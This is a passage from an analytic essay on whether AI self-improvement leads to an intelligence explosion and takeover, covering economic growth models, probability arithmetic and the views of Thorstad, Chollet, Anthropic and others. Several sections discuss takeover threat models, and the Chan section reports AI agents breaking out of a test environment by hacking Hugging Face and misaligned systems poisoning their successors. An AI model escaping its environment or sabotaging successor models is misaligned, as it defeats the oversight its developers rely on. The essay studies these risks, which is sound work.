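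The proportionality thesis assumes that "10% more intelligent" means something. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that proportionality requires quantities that can be multiplied. If we can only rank systems from less to more intelligent, we can't compare them by percentages, and the thesis can't be stated. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions whether we can even rank them, since a very capable AI system may fail at tasks people find obvious.

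Chalmers avoids this problem by basing the argument on any ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming, instead of on general intelligence. The argument then requires programming ability to correlate with the abilities people worry about. Programming ability might explode without much improvement in waging war or persuading people, and then the explosion would not lead to takeover.

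The thesis also assumes that an intelligent system will be good at design. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) objects that a system can learn to understand text or prove mathematical identities without being able to improve the algorithm it used to learn. By 2016, people had made every improvement to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks.

In support of the thesis, Chalmers says that a relatively small gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when good ideas were still easy to find, and that it can't show that returns would hold up over a long series of improvements. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more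 intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and it's hard to see why the gap in design ability should count as small.

Bales and colleagues also want more evidence, but they find the thesis "less outlandish" than it first appears. It has to hold only for the steps needed to reach superintelligence. The gains can also come indirectly, when an AI system gives human engineers an idea, and after years of trial and error. Allowing for such gains makes the thesis more believable but the process slower. A slower process is compatible with Chalmers's view, since he allows decades for the last step, but not with the view that the whole process will take months.

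### Bostrom on effort and progress

Bostrom models the growth rate of a system's intelligence as optimization power (design effort, weighted by quality) divided by recalcitrance (the effort needed for one more unit of improvement). He supposes that once AI does most of the design work, optimization power grows in proportion to the system's intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, the growth rate is proportional to *I* divided by 1/*I*, or *I*², which produces the hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity on a finite date.

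Much depends on whether progress gets easier as systems improve. Bostrom's evidence that it does is roughly Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If capacity doubles every 18 months under constant effort, then each unit of improvement must require less effort than the last. Thorstad objects that growth in transistor counts is not growth in intelligence, and that effort was far from constant, as the eighteen-fold fall in research productivity shows. He takes this history as evidence that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, rises.

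That defeats Bostrom's argument for the 1/*I* assumption. But it doesn't show how fast recalcitrance rises in software, where a developer can also add researchers by copying AI systems instead of hiring people.

Bostrom gives five other reasons to expect low recalcitrance, and Thorstad finds three of them plausible but modest. These are that developers could speed up a computer emulation of a human brain, give a system more to read, or run it on better hardware. On the second, Thorstad notes that humanity already has the whole Library of Congress and has gained only so much from it. The remaining two reasons are that one clever software insight might produce superintelligence, or that a system might reach a point where it takes over its own improvement, using its general reasoning. Thorstad considers these restatements of the intelligence explosion hypothesis, since Bostrom offers no evidence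 that either is likely.

### Chollet on situations and science

François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, thinks the idea of a brain improving itself is mistaken because intelligence always depends on a situation. In an essay that Yudkowsky answers passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Chollet argues that a human mind needs a human body, an upbringing and a civilization's stock of books and tools, and that children who grow up without human culture can't acquire language later. He compares improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting more goods. He also argues that if brains were what mattered, people with exceptionally high IQs would have taken over the world.

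Yudkowsky answers that human brains are all much the same, so we can learn little from the differences among people about what other designs could do. People passed on their knowledge of Go through teachers and centuries of recorded games, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed all of it in three days by playing itself. So a system can sometimes do without inherited culture, at least where it can generate its own experience. Chollet's point about culture is stronger in medicine, where the experience has to come from patients.

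Chollet also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. But that average includes worlds where a coin that has landed heads a thousand times is no more likely to land heads again. *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum reply to Chollet, points out that a superintelligence would only have to outperform people in this universe.

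Chollet's argument from science is better. He accepts that self-improvement is real, but in AI Podcast's *François Chollet* he says that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. He estimates that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years, although far more people were working on it. He says the rapid growth in published papers doesn't count against this, because the number of papers measures the resources that science consumes. If exponentially growing effort has produced roughly linear progress, adding many AI researchers might only keep progress linear.

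Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science but blames human institutions and brains. Every newborn has to learn everything from the start, whereas a developer can copy what an AI system knows. Against Chollet's claim that self-improving systems never achieve exponential progress in practice, he also cites world economic output, which has grown exponentially for a long time. This growth refutes Chollet's claim, but Thorstad's hypothesis requires growth that is faster than exponential. Calling progress in physics "linear" is also questionable, since there is no agreed unit for the size of a discovery.

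Chollet and MIRI disagree least about bottlenecks. Chollet asserts that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In its reply, MIRI imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster than humans and guesses that progress might be only 50 times faster. On those numbers, bottlenecks would eliminate 95% of the speedup, but the researchers would still do fifty years' work in one year.

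### What 2025 and 2026 changed

The premise that AI systems don't improve AI has held up worst. By August 2026, Anthropic's models were doing about a quarter of its research and development work largely on their own. People still make many of the important decisions, but not every improvement comes from human designers anymore.

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay written when GPT-4 was a leading model, listed developments that would change its author's mind. One was AI moving beyond routine coding into work such as optimizing training algorithms, which has happened. Another was less dependence on data written by people, which has partly happened, since models now also learn from practice on problems with checkable answers. The essay also predicted that generative AI would level off well short of superhuman general intelligence, and there is no sign of that yet.

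The first test was whether progress continues without exponential growth in spending. Developers have kept adding chips and staff, so the fast progress of these two years doesn't show what AI researchers would achieve on a fixed budget. Thorstad's objection to the Turing example also applies, because two good years are a short and possibly early part of the curve. His points about ideas getting harder to find and about bottlenecks still hold too, since a frontier training run takes months and experiments have to share a limited supply of chips.

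Chollet's description of AI as "hyper specialized" no longer fits well, now that the same models write software, break into networks and manipulate people. He had partly changed his view by January 2025, after AI systems passed ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles he designed to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. In remarks reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, he said that passing shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but is rather weak evidence of how close a system is to human intelligence.

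### If there is no explosion

Thorstad thinks that without an intelligence explosion, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's case would be seriously weakened, because slower progress would give rivals time to compete and people time to react. Anyone who still predicted catastrophe would have to explain how one AI system could dominate the rest, how it could do so much damage without vastly superhuman abilities, and why people should act now instead of leaving the problem to better-informed successors. He adds that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of destroying humanity.

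Bales and colleagues describe two ways AI systems could gain power without an intelligence explosion. The systems might become so numerous that they could seize power by cooperating, even if none was much more capable than a person. Or people might gradually hand over power because the systems are useful, as when a military gives them control of its drones. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites work that maps the many separate paths to catastrophe, on the grounds that readers often mistake them for a single chain.

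Takeover also requires less than Thorstad's comparison with nuclear weapons implies. An AI system could gain lasting control while leaving nearly everyone alive, particularly if people had already given it the jobs that would have let them resist. A slow transition would give people more chances to notice and take those jobs back, but it wouldn't guarantee that they did.

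## The view that takeover is possible but not settled in advance

Thorstad doubts that an explosion will happen, while Yudkowsky and Soares think that people would lose control of a superintelligence with or without one. Other researchers think that an explosion may well be coming and could end in takeover, but that the outcome still depends on facts nobody knows yet and on what people do.

### Chan and colleagues on steering an explosion

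Chan and colleagues defended this position in September 2026. The co-authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so the view has support inside the companies that are automating their own research. Chan and colleagues claim that there is a "coherent pathway" to a software intelligence explosion and that the existing evidence is consistent with it, which is much weaker than predicting that one will happen. The process could still be slowed by a shortage of training data or by the diminishing returns and bottlenecks that Thorstad emphasizes. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on compute mixed, and they have no direct evidence on slow processes such as training runs.

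People who hold this view expect an intelligence explosion to increase three kinds of risk. Dangerous capabilities could arrive faster than society can adapt to them. A state or company could use its lead to escape the checks that normally restrain it, which would be a seizure of power by people rather than an AI takeover. People could also lose control of the AI systems.

Automating AI research makes that loss of control more likely. As people do less of the research, they get fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. Developers could ask AI systems to watch other AI systems, but nobody yet knows how to make that reliable, and recent models have become harder to oversee. A misaligned system could then "poison" the successor it is working on, or break out of its own test environment, as the OpenAI agents did when they hacked Hugging Face. On this view, an explosion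 removes the people who would have noticed a warning, as well as shortening the warning, which is its main effect in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

Chan and colleagues also list reasons why things might go better. AI systems could become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before they are superhuman at everything, which would give people time to respond. Scientific experiments and new supply chains would still take time. AI could speed up safety research, and if rivals catch up quickly, no single actor gets far ahead. None of this is guaranteed. They conclude that governments should prepare now to monitor, steer and adapt to an explosion, because once one begins, "the window for action may close".

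That warning makes their position less reassuring than it sounds. If the window does close, takeover could be avoidable in 2026 and unavoidable a few years later. Someone could agree with them that takeover is avoidable now and still accept that it would be inevitable once an intelligence explosion was under way.

### Anthropic's three futures

Anthropic calls full recursive self-improvement "not inevitable" and describes three ways AI development could go. In the first, progress stalls. Curves that look exponential may turn out to be S-shaped, the judgment that makes a great researcher may not come from more data and compute, or the world may run short of chips and electricity. Anthropic includes this future "for completeness" but doesn't think it likely, because every capability it can measure has kept improving.

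In the second future, AI systems do most of the development work while people choose the research directions and judge the results. Anthropic thinks we are probably heading toward this future. Progress compounds, but bottlenecks remain. Human review of AI-written code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. In the third future, AI systems design and train their own successors, the pace depends largely on available compute, and people mostly check the work. Anthropic considers this plausible.

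Anthropic counts alignment in the third future among the things it is least certain about. The models might be well aligned and good enough at research to solve problems that people have not, or wise enough to halt development if they couldn't. Or the rare misalignment in today's models could compound from one generation to the next, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". Anthropic adds that people may be unable to build the tools that would tell them which of these is happening. The outcome could then be uncertain and still outside anyone's control, because people who can't tell whether each new model is better or worse aligned than the last don't know when to stop.

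Anthropic also discusses loss of control only in the third future. Its examples of harm in the second are surveillance and manipulation by people. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while people still directed OpenAI's research, so keeping people in charge of the research agenda doesn't by itself keep AI systems under control.

### What AI researchers told interviewers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews cover what individual researchers think, which company statements don't show. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. The 14 main questions covered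 how AI might speed up AI research, whether companies would release such systems or keep them for themselves, and what the risks were and how to reduce them. One question was whether the researcher expected an intelligence explosion and whether they were skeptical of any part of it.

Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves, though 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven brought up compute as a limit. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI systems can already produce plenty of both.

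People at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One former company researcher attributed the difference to having watched earlier objections fail. An academic said that anyone who raised these scenarios in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". More skeptical participants pointed out that companies have investors to impress. These are reasons people might hold their beliefs, but they don't establish who is right. The evidence has since shifted toward the company researchers' view, at least on capability. Some participants described AI systems that could handle one or two hours of software work and looked ahead to 40-hour research projects. The best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts anywhere from hours to days.

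It is easy to read too much into the figure of 20 out of 25. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom about 14% agreed to take part, and people who worry about automated research were probably more willing to spend an hour discussing it. Ten of the 25 came through personal networks and recommendations. More importantly, the interviewers did not ask how likely takeover was. In 18 interviews, participants worried that automated research would amplify every other AI risk, and in 17 they worried that society would not keep up. Both are reasons to take an intelligence explosion seriously, but a researcher can have these worries and still think takeover is improbable.

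The interviews are also relevant to whether outsiders could intervene in time. Field and colleagues report in their abstract that 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable systems for internal use, though their results section gives a lower figure, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer. Either way, many of these researchers thought the crucial period might happen out of public view.

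### Four survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) describe four main ways humanity could survive powerful AI, any one of which would be enough. In a "technical plateau", nobody can build extremely powerful AI because the science is too hard. In a "cultural plateau", people ban the research. In the alignment story, extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity. In the oversight story, some systems do have such a reason, but people reliably detect them and switch them off.

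Cappelen and colleagues cite recursive self-improvement as a reason to doubt that AI will reach a technical plateau, but they don't rely on it, because human-level systems could be dangerous enough in large numbers. They are also thinking in thousands of years, so an obstacle that lasts for decades wouldn't be enough to protect us. This makes Thorstad's objections less reassuring, because they count against a rapid explosion, but slow progress can still go a very long way in a thousand years.

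A ban is difficult because people disagree about the danger, powerful AI is tempting, and a developer who stops still faces the risks its rivals create. Cappelen and colleagues think that accidents might change people's minds. Small accidents are likely but don't persuade many people, while an accident big enough to persuade everyone is less likely and might itself be the catastrophe. It also has to be obvious that the AI caused the accident and that no simple fix would have prevented it. In the Hugging Face break-in, the AI's role is much clearer than the lack of a simple fix, because a developer can always promise to isolate its tests properly next time.

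Alignment doesn't require AI systems to love humanity. A system that cared only about obscure mathematics might leave people alone. But developers want AI workers that help one company beat another, which puts the systems in conflict with some people. Most goals also use scarce resources. And if a harmlessly indifferent system ignored people and pursued its own interests, developers would build another one they could use. This last point is a good one because it doesn't depend on any theory about what intelligent systems want.

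Oversight has to work for a very long time, and every safeguard depends on something that can fail, such as a person noticing the problem or an off switch working. AI systems could help improve the safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues reply that new capabilities will sometimes arrive before the safeguards for them, and that developers who find their systems safe will then build more powerful ones.

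They estimate the chance of destruction by multiplying together the chance that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They illustrate this with imaginary people who have different outlooks. The middle columns show the chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones have failed.

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
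| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist puts the chance of survival at 99.99% and the pessimist puts it at 34%, so their estimates of the chance of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply that factor to the chances of survival, which differ by a factor of about three. They regard the strong optimist as unreasonable and conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who puts the chance of either kind of plateau at 80% still has a 20% chance of facing extremely powerful AI. To keep the overall risk below 5%, that person needs at least 75% confidence that alignment or oversight will work.

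This is a good argument against complacency, but it doesn't support the claim that takeover is inevitable. Even the pessimist gives humanity about a one in three chance of surviving. For destruction to be 95% likely, each of the four stories would need about a 98.7% chance of failing.

These figures are also not estimates of takeover. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They exclude cases in which AI systems have political control but leave people fairly free in their private lives. In one of their happier alignment stories, AI systems run the world government and people flourish, which would be a takeover if people had not wanted it. But their figures include terrorists using AI to destroy humanity, which would not be a takeover.

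### Multiplying the five links

The probabilities of the five links in the argument from self-improvement to takeover multiply in the same way. Raising each link from 80% to 95% raises the chance that they all hold from about 33% to about 77% (0.95^5 ≈ 0.77), which still leaves nearly one chance in four that takeover doesn't happen. For takeover to be 95% likely, each link needs a probability of about 99%. So someone can be quite confident of every link and still not be justified in calling takeover inevitable.

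The conditional claim is easier to defend. It assumes that AI can do AI research and that developers let it, which leaves only the other three links uncertain. If each is 80% likely, the chance that all three hold is 51%, and if each is 95% likely, it is 86%. For the overall chance to reach 95%, each link must still be more than 98% likely.

The same arithmetic shows how much several weak safeguards can achieve together. Suppose that takeover can happen only if four safeguards all fail, and that each fails half the time. If they fail independently, all four fail in only about 6% of cases (0.5^4 = 0.0625). On these numbers, takeover is unlikely, though a 6% chance of it would still be alarming.

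Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat the arguments for AI catastrophe as "aiming at plausibility rather than very high probability or proof". They find little consensus on how likely a catastrophe is, and cite the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2022 estimate of more than 10% by 2070. Treating the arguments as aiming at plausibility seems fair, since they depend on a chain of uncertain steps.

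### Objections to multiplying

Safeguards may all fail for the same reason. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of the four safeguards fails 90% of the time, and if it is easy, each fails 10% of the time. Each safeguard still fails half the time on average, but the chance that all four fail is about 33%, more than five times what it would be if they failed independently.

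Multiplying the probabilities of correlated failures gives the right answer if each probability takes the earlier failures into account. In this example, the first safeguard has a 50% chance of failing. If all the earlier ones have failed, the second has an 82% chance, the third 89% and the fourth 90%. The danger is that people imagine three failures and still give the fourth safeguard a 50% chance of failing. The steps in the takeover argument are correlated too. If AI improves itself very quickly, it is probably also more likely to gain decisive power.

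Safeguards can also undermine one another, since better oversight can make a ban on AI development less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and ten years later a stronger AI gets past the safety system and destroys humanity. They conclude that preventing an accident may have a hidden downside, not that people should let accidents happen.

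Yudkowsky went further in 2016 and named a "multiple-stage fallacy". His example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which made the nomination about 2% likely. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but the chance on prediction markets was 74%, and Trump won the nomination.

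Yudkowsky identifies several errors behind estimates that multiply the probabilities of many stages. People don't update enough on the assumption that the earlier stages have happened. They forget that there may be other routes to the same result. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone who divides an event into enough stages can make it look almost impossible. If each of ten stages has a true chance of 98% but a cautious person writes 80%, the estimate for the whole event is 11% instead of 82%.

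Not everyone accepted that this was a fallacy. Yudkowsky had also criticized the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate that cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later, would probably fail. Kaufman replied that his probabilities already took the earlier stages into account. Another person in the discussion recalled that the best forecasters in a large forecasting tournament multiplied probabilities this way all the time. The method is sound as long as the probabilities being multiplied are sound. An estimate can also be inflated by listing many routes to takeover. Someone who lists twenty independent routes and gives each a 10% chance will conclude that takeover is about 88% likely.

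The dispute has come up again over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a review of the book, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated the risk of extinction or disempowerment by misaligned AI at 2.6%. The estimate combines a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, a 70% chance that ordinary training aligns them well enough, a 70% chance that better methods work if it doesn't, a 60% chance that people shut the systems down after near misses, and a 20% chance that the AI couldn't win anyway. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, objects that these stages leave out other routes to disaster, such as people gradually losing their influence to AI systems. Bentham's Bulldog said that each probability assumes the earlier safeguards have failed, but Harms doubts that stating this assumption is enough, because it is hard to imagine those failures vividly and adjust the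 estimates to match.

Harms's best objection is that the first stage counts the possibility of a worldwide ban. Harms thinks "We might stop, therefore my P(doom) is low" is bad reasoning when the question is whether to stop. Without the two stages in which people might not build the systems or might shut them down, Bentham's Bulldog's other figures give about 7% instead of 2.6% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.072). The higher figure is more useful for deciding whether to go ahead. It is still far from the near-certainty in the book's title, so the disagreement is mostly about alignment rather than arithmetic.

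Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, suggests using both methods. Listing ways we could survive tends to overestimate the risk, because we may miss some of them, while listing ways we could be destroyed tends to underestimate it for the same reason. Dung therefore treats the results as an upper and a lower bound. If the lower bound comes out above the upper one, at least one estimate must be wrong. The bounds hold only if the individual probabilities are sound, though, and a pessimist and an optimist will still get different answers from the same list.

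Dung's example of a missed survival story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, where the others would stop any one that tried to destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues count this as an unusual form of oversight, but Dung points out that people might have no control over some of these systems. Humanity could survive in such a world but might no longer govern it, so the story is a better argument against inevitable extinction than against inevitable takeover.

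### Risk that repeats every year

Even if takeover is unlikely in any particular year, it could be practically certain over a long enough period. Cappelen and colleagues use this argument against oversight, saying that small risks accumulate over thousands of years. Suppose there is a 2% chance of takeover in each year that it hasn't yet happened. The chance of avoiding it for *n* years is then 0.98^*n*, so the risk is 64% over 50 years, 87% over 100 and 99.8% over 300.

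The result assumes that the yearly risk never falls. If it starts at 2% and shrinks by a tenth each year, the total risk over all future time is only about 18%. If it falls more slowly, the total may still approach 100%. This happens if the risk is 2% in the first year, half of 2% in the second, a third of 2% in the third and so on, although the total after a thousand years is still only about 14%.

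Harms, though very pessimistic about AI, uses a similar calculation as an example of bad reasoning. A 99% chance of surviving each year implies a 63% chance of doom within a century, but someone who assigns 99% to the year 2093 knows almost nothing about that year. As in other arguments with multiple stages, the mistake is failing to update each estimate on the earlier stages having happened. Anyone who reaches 2093 without a takeover has presumably lived alongside powerful AI for decades, which is evidence that something is keeping it under control, and the estimate for that year should take this into account.

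Cappelen and colleagues reasonably answer that the AI systems won't stay the same. Decades of safety with one kind of system provide rather little evidence about a much more powerful one, and if developers keep building stronger systems, the yearly risk could rise. Assuming a constant 2% risk is therefore as hard to justify as assuming a steady fall. People could make a fall more likely by waiting to build each new system until they understood the last one.

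## How returns on research effort decide whether progress accelerates

Once AI systems do the research, the speed of AI progress determines how long people have to understand one system before the next arrives. Each improvement produces a better researcher, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas. Simple mathematical models can show which effect is stronger, but only if they are given numerical estimates.

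### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

An AI system that gets better at designing AI can use that improvement to design a still better system. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) calls the gains from this process "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

He introduces the idea with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. The physicist Enrico Fermi's team had stacked uranium and graphite bricks into a pile. The reaction would grow only if *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to, was above 1. Fermi's *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down.

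The reaction took as long as two minutes to double only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, when fragments of the split atoms decay. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. So *k* determined whether the reaction grew, but people had time to respond only because of the delay. Most later work on AI has concentrated on the equivalent of *k* and paid much less attention to the equivalent of the delay.

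Yudkowsky sketches an outcome for each range of *k*. If *k* is below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle", in which millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only a little more than one, and nobody thinks them worth the cost. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth, giving people some chance to adjust. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson. If *k* is well above 1 and the returns come quickly, the AI can rewrite its own software, or buy or steal more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Yudkowsky expected this last outcome, an intelligence explosion.

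Fermi had calculated in advance that the pile would become self-sustaining between its 56th and 57th layers of uranium. Yudkowsky thought nobody understood AI well enough to make predictions of that kind. He asked for formal models that evidence could rule out, and most of these have come from economics.

### The standard model

The usual starting point is a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI software, it is:

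rate of progress = δ · *L*^λ · *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is software efficiency, the amount of useful work a company gets from each unit of computing hardware. *L* is research labor, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ is at most 1 because people working at the same time partly repeat one another's work, and some steps have to wait for others. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before.

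A company with human researchers can keep up the pace only by hiring more of them. Once AI systems do all the research, the company gets its labor by running them on its own hardware, so *L* equals the amount of hardware, *C*, multiplied by *A*. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting *C* × *A* for *L* gives:

rate of progress = δ · *C*^λ · *A*^(1+λ−β)

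If the exponent on *A* is 1, efficiency grows exponentially. If it is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises as the software improves. This happens when λ is greater than β, which means the ratio *r* = λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio, the returns to research effort, is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers can therefore estimate *r* from the history of human research, before AI has taken over the work.

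Papers define *r* differently. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. The threshold is 1 on either definition, but other values differ. With λ at 0.95 and β at 0.5, the ratio λ/β is 1.9 and Ord's exponent is 1.45.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the threshold with an example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month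 and a half, and progress is speeding up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if the number of papers needed more than doubles from one doubling to the next.

### Three worked cases

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, shows that in the simple model, where labor is the only input, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The following cases all set β at 0.5 and assume the first doubling takes a year.

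| λ | *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | When the model reaches infinity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 7% longer | 13.9 years | Never |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years | After about 15 years |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 27% shorter | 3.6 years | After about 3.7 years |

The model can reach infinity because infinitely many shrinking intervals can add up to a finite time. With *r* at 1.2, the doublings take 1 year, 0.93 years, 0.87 years and so on, and the total never exceeds 15 years. With *r* at 1.9, the first ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take nearly all of the 3.7 years. In the model, the infinitely many that remain all happen in the last two months, which is a good reason not to take that part literally.

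The starting pace matters as much as *r*. If the first doubling takes a month instead of a year, every figure in the table changes from years to months. Even the slowest case, which counts as a fizzle in the model, then reaches a thousandfold improvement in 14 months. If people had previously been doubling efficiency once a year, the same improvement would have taken them ten years.

These cases also involve growing efficiency, not growing intelligence. Ord notes that the standard model describes a "labour explosion", in which a company gets ever more researchers of the same quality. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. But the model may overestimate progress by assuming that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*,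 objects that this assumption implies some number of first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

### When hardware stays fixed

The standard model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so in the model an unlimited supply of researchers can keep making progress with no more chips than they started with. Whether that is possible in reality depends on how far labor can replace experiments.

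Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Careful thought may be a substitute for experiments if better researchers can rule out bad ideas without testing them. Complements are inputs that have to grow together. A trucking company with ten trucks will not deliver much more with a thousand drivers than with twenty. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

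Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assume fixed hardware and find that if labor and compute are substitutes, the condition for an explosion is still that λ exceeds β. If σ is exactly 1, λ must first be multiplied by labor's share in research. With a share of one half, the values of *r* in the three worked cases fall to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.95, so none of them leads to an explosion.

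If labor and compute are complements, fixed hardware caps research output, however many AI researchers there are. Software progress can then become explosive only if ideas get *easier* to find as software improves. But in that case a constant number of human researchers would have been enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The ceiling on how much AI labor alone can speed up software progress depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson gives labor and compute equal weight and calculates how much faster software would improve with unlimited AI labor and the same chips. Progress can at most double in speed when σ is 0.5, but it can go up to 32 times faster when σ is 0.83 and about a thousand times faster when σ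 is 0.91. Economists' estimates for other industries mostly imply low ceilings, but they come from cases where the ratio of labor to capital changed by a factor of about two. Davidson calls applying them to a millionfold increase in labor a heroic extrapolation.

Progress can still be fast after a ceiling on research output stops it from accelerating. Suppose that efficiency has been doubling once a year, that β is 0.5, and that AI labor immediately raises research output to a ceiling of 32 times its previous level. The next doubling takes 11 days, and each later one takes 41% longer than the last. After ten doublings, the doubling time is back to a year, but the software has become a thousand times as efficient in only 2.3 years. That is faster than the most explosive of the three worked cases, even though the feedback loop has stopped. To rule out such rapid progress, a critic has to show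 that compute will become a bottleneck early, not just eventually.

Davidson also questions whether fixed hardware means a fixed number of experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Labor and experiments then both grow with *A*. Even if they are strong complements, the condition for an explosion is again that λ is greater than β.

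The skeptic can answer that experiments count only if they are close in size to the largest current models. The second version of Whitfill and Wu's model measures experiments this way, dividing research compute by the compute used to train a leading model. More efficient algorithms don't change that ratio. Davidson replies that training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of chips over the past decade, so the number of such experiments fell, yet algorithms kept improving. That is a good reply, though AI companies were also hiring rapidly, which could have hidden the effect of running fewer experiments.

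Holding hardware fixed is a simplification. Better AI brings in money, which pays for more chips and data to improve AI further. In Cunningham and colleagues' most general model, these economic loops add to the software loop, and acceleration can sustain itself even if the software loop is too weak on its own. Economic loops are slower, so if the software loop failed, some kinds of explosion could still happen, but later.

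### When some tasks still need people

The standard model assumes that AI does all the research. Tadepalli drops this assumption and distinguishes two kinds of progress. Efficiency determines how much work AI systems get out of each chip on tasks they can already do, and capability determines the share of research tasks they can do at all. The tasks are complements, so good performance on some can't fully make up for slow progress on others.

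If only efficiency improves, AI systems do their part of the work faster and faster, until the work left to people limits the pace of research. If people still do a tenth of the tasks and every task is needed in a fixed proportion (σ = 0), research can never go more than ten times faster, which is the limit in Thorstad's bottleneck argument. If tasks can partly replace one another (σ = 0.5), the limit is a hundredfold, and it rises to 400-fold when the human share falls to a twentieth. For progress to keep accelerating, the human share of AI research therefore has to keep shrinking fast enough, but it doesn't have to reach zero.

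Now suppose only capability improves. AI systems take over one task after another, but the company has no more AI labor than before and has to spread the same chips over more work. Total research output can't exceed what the existing people and chips can supply.

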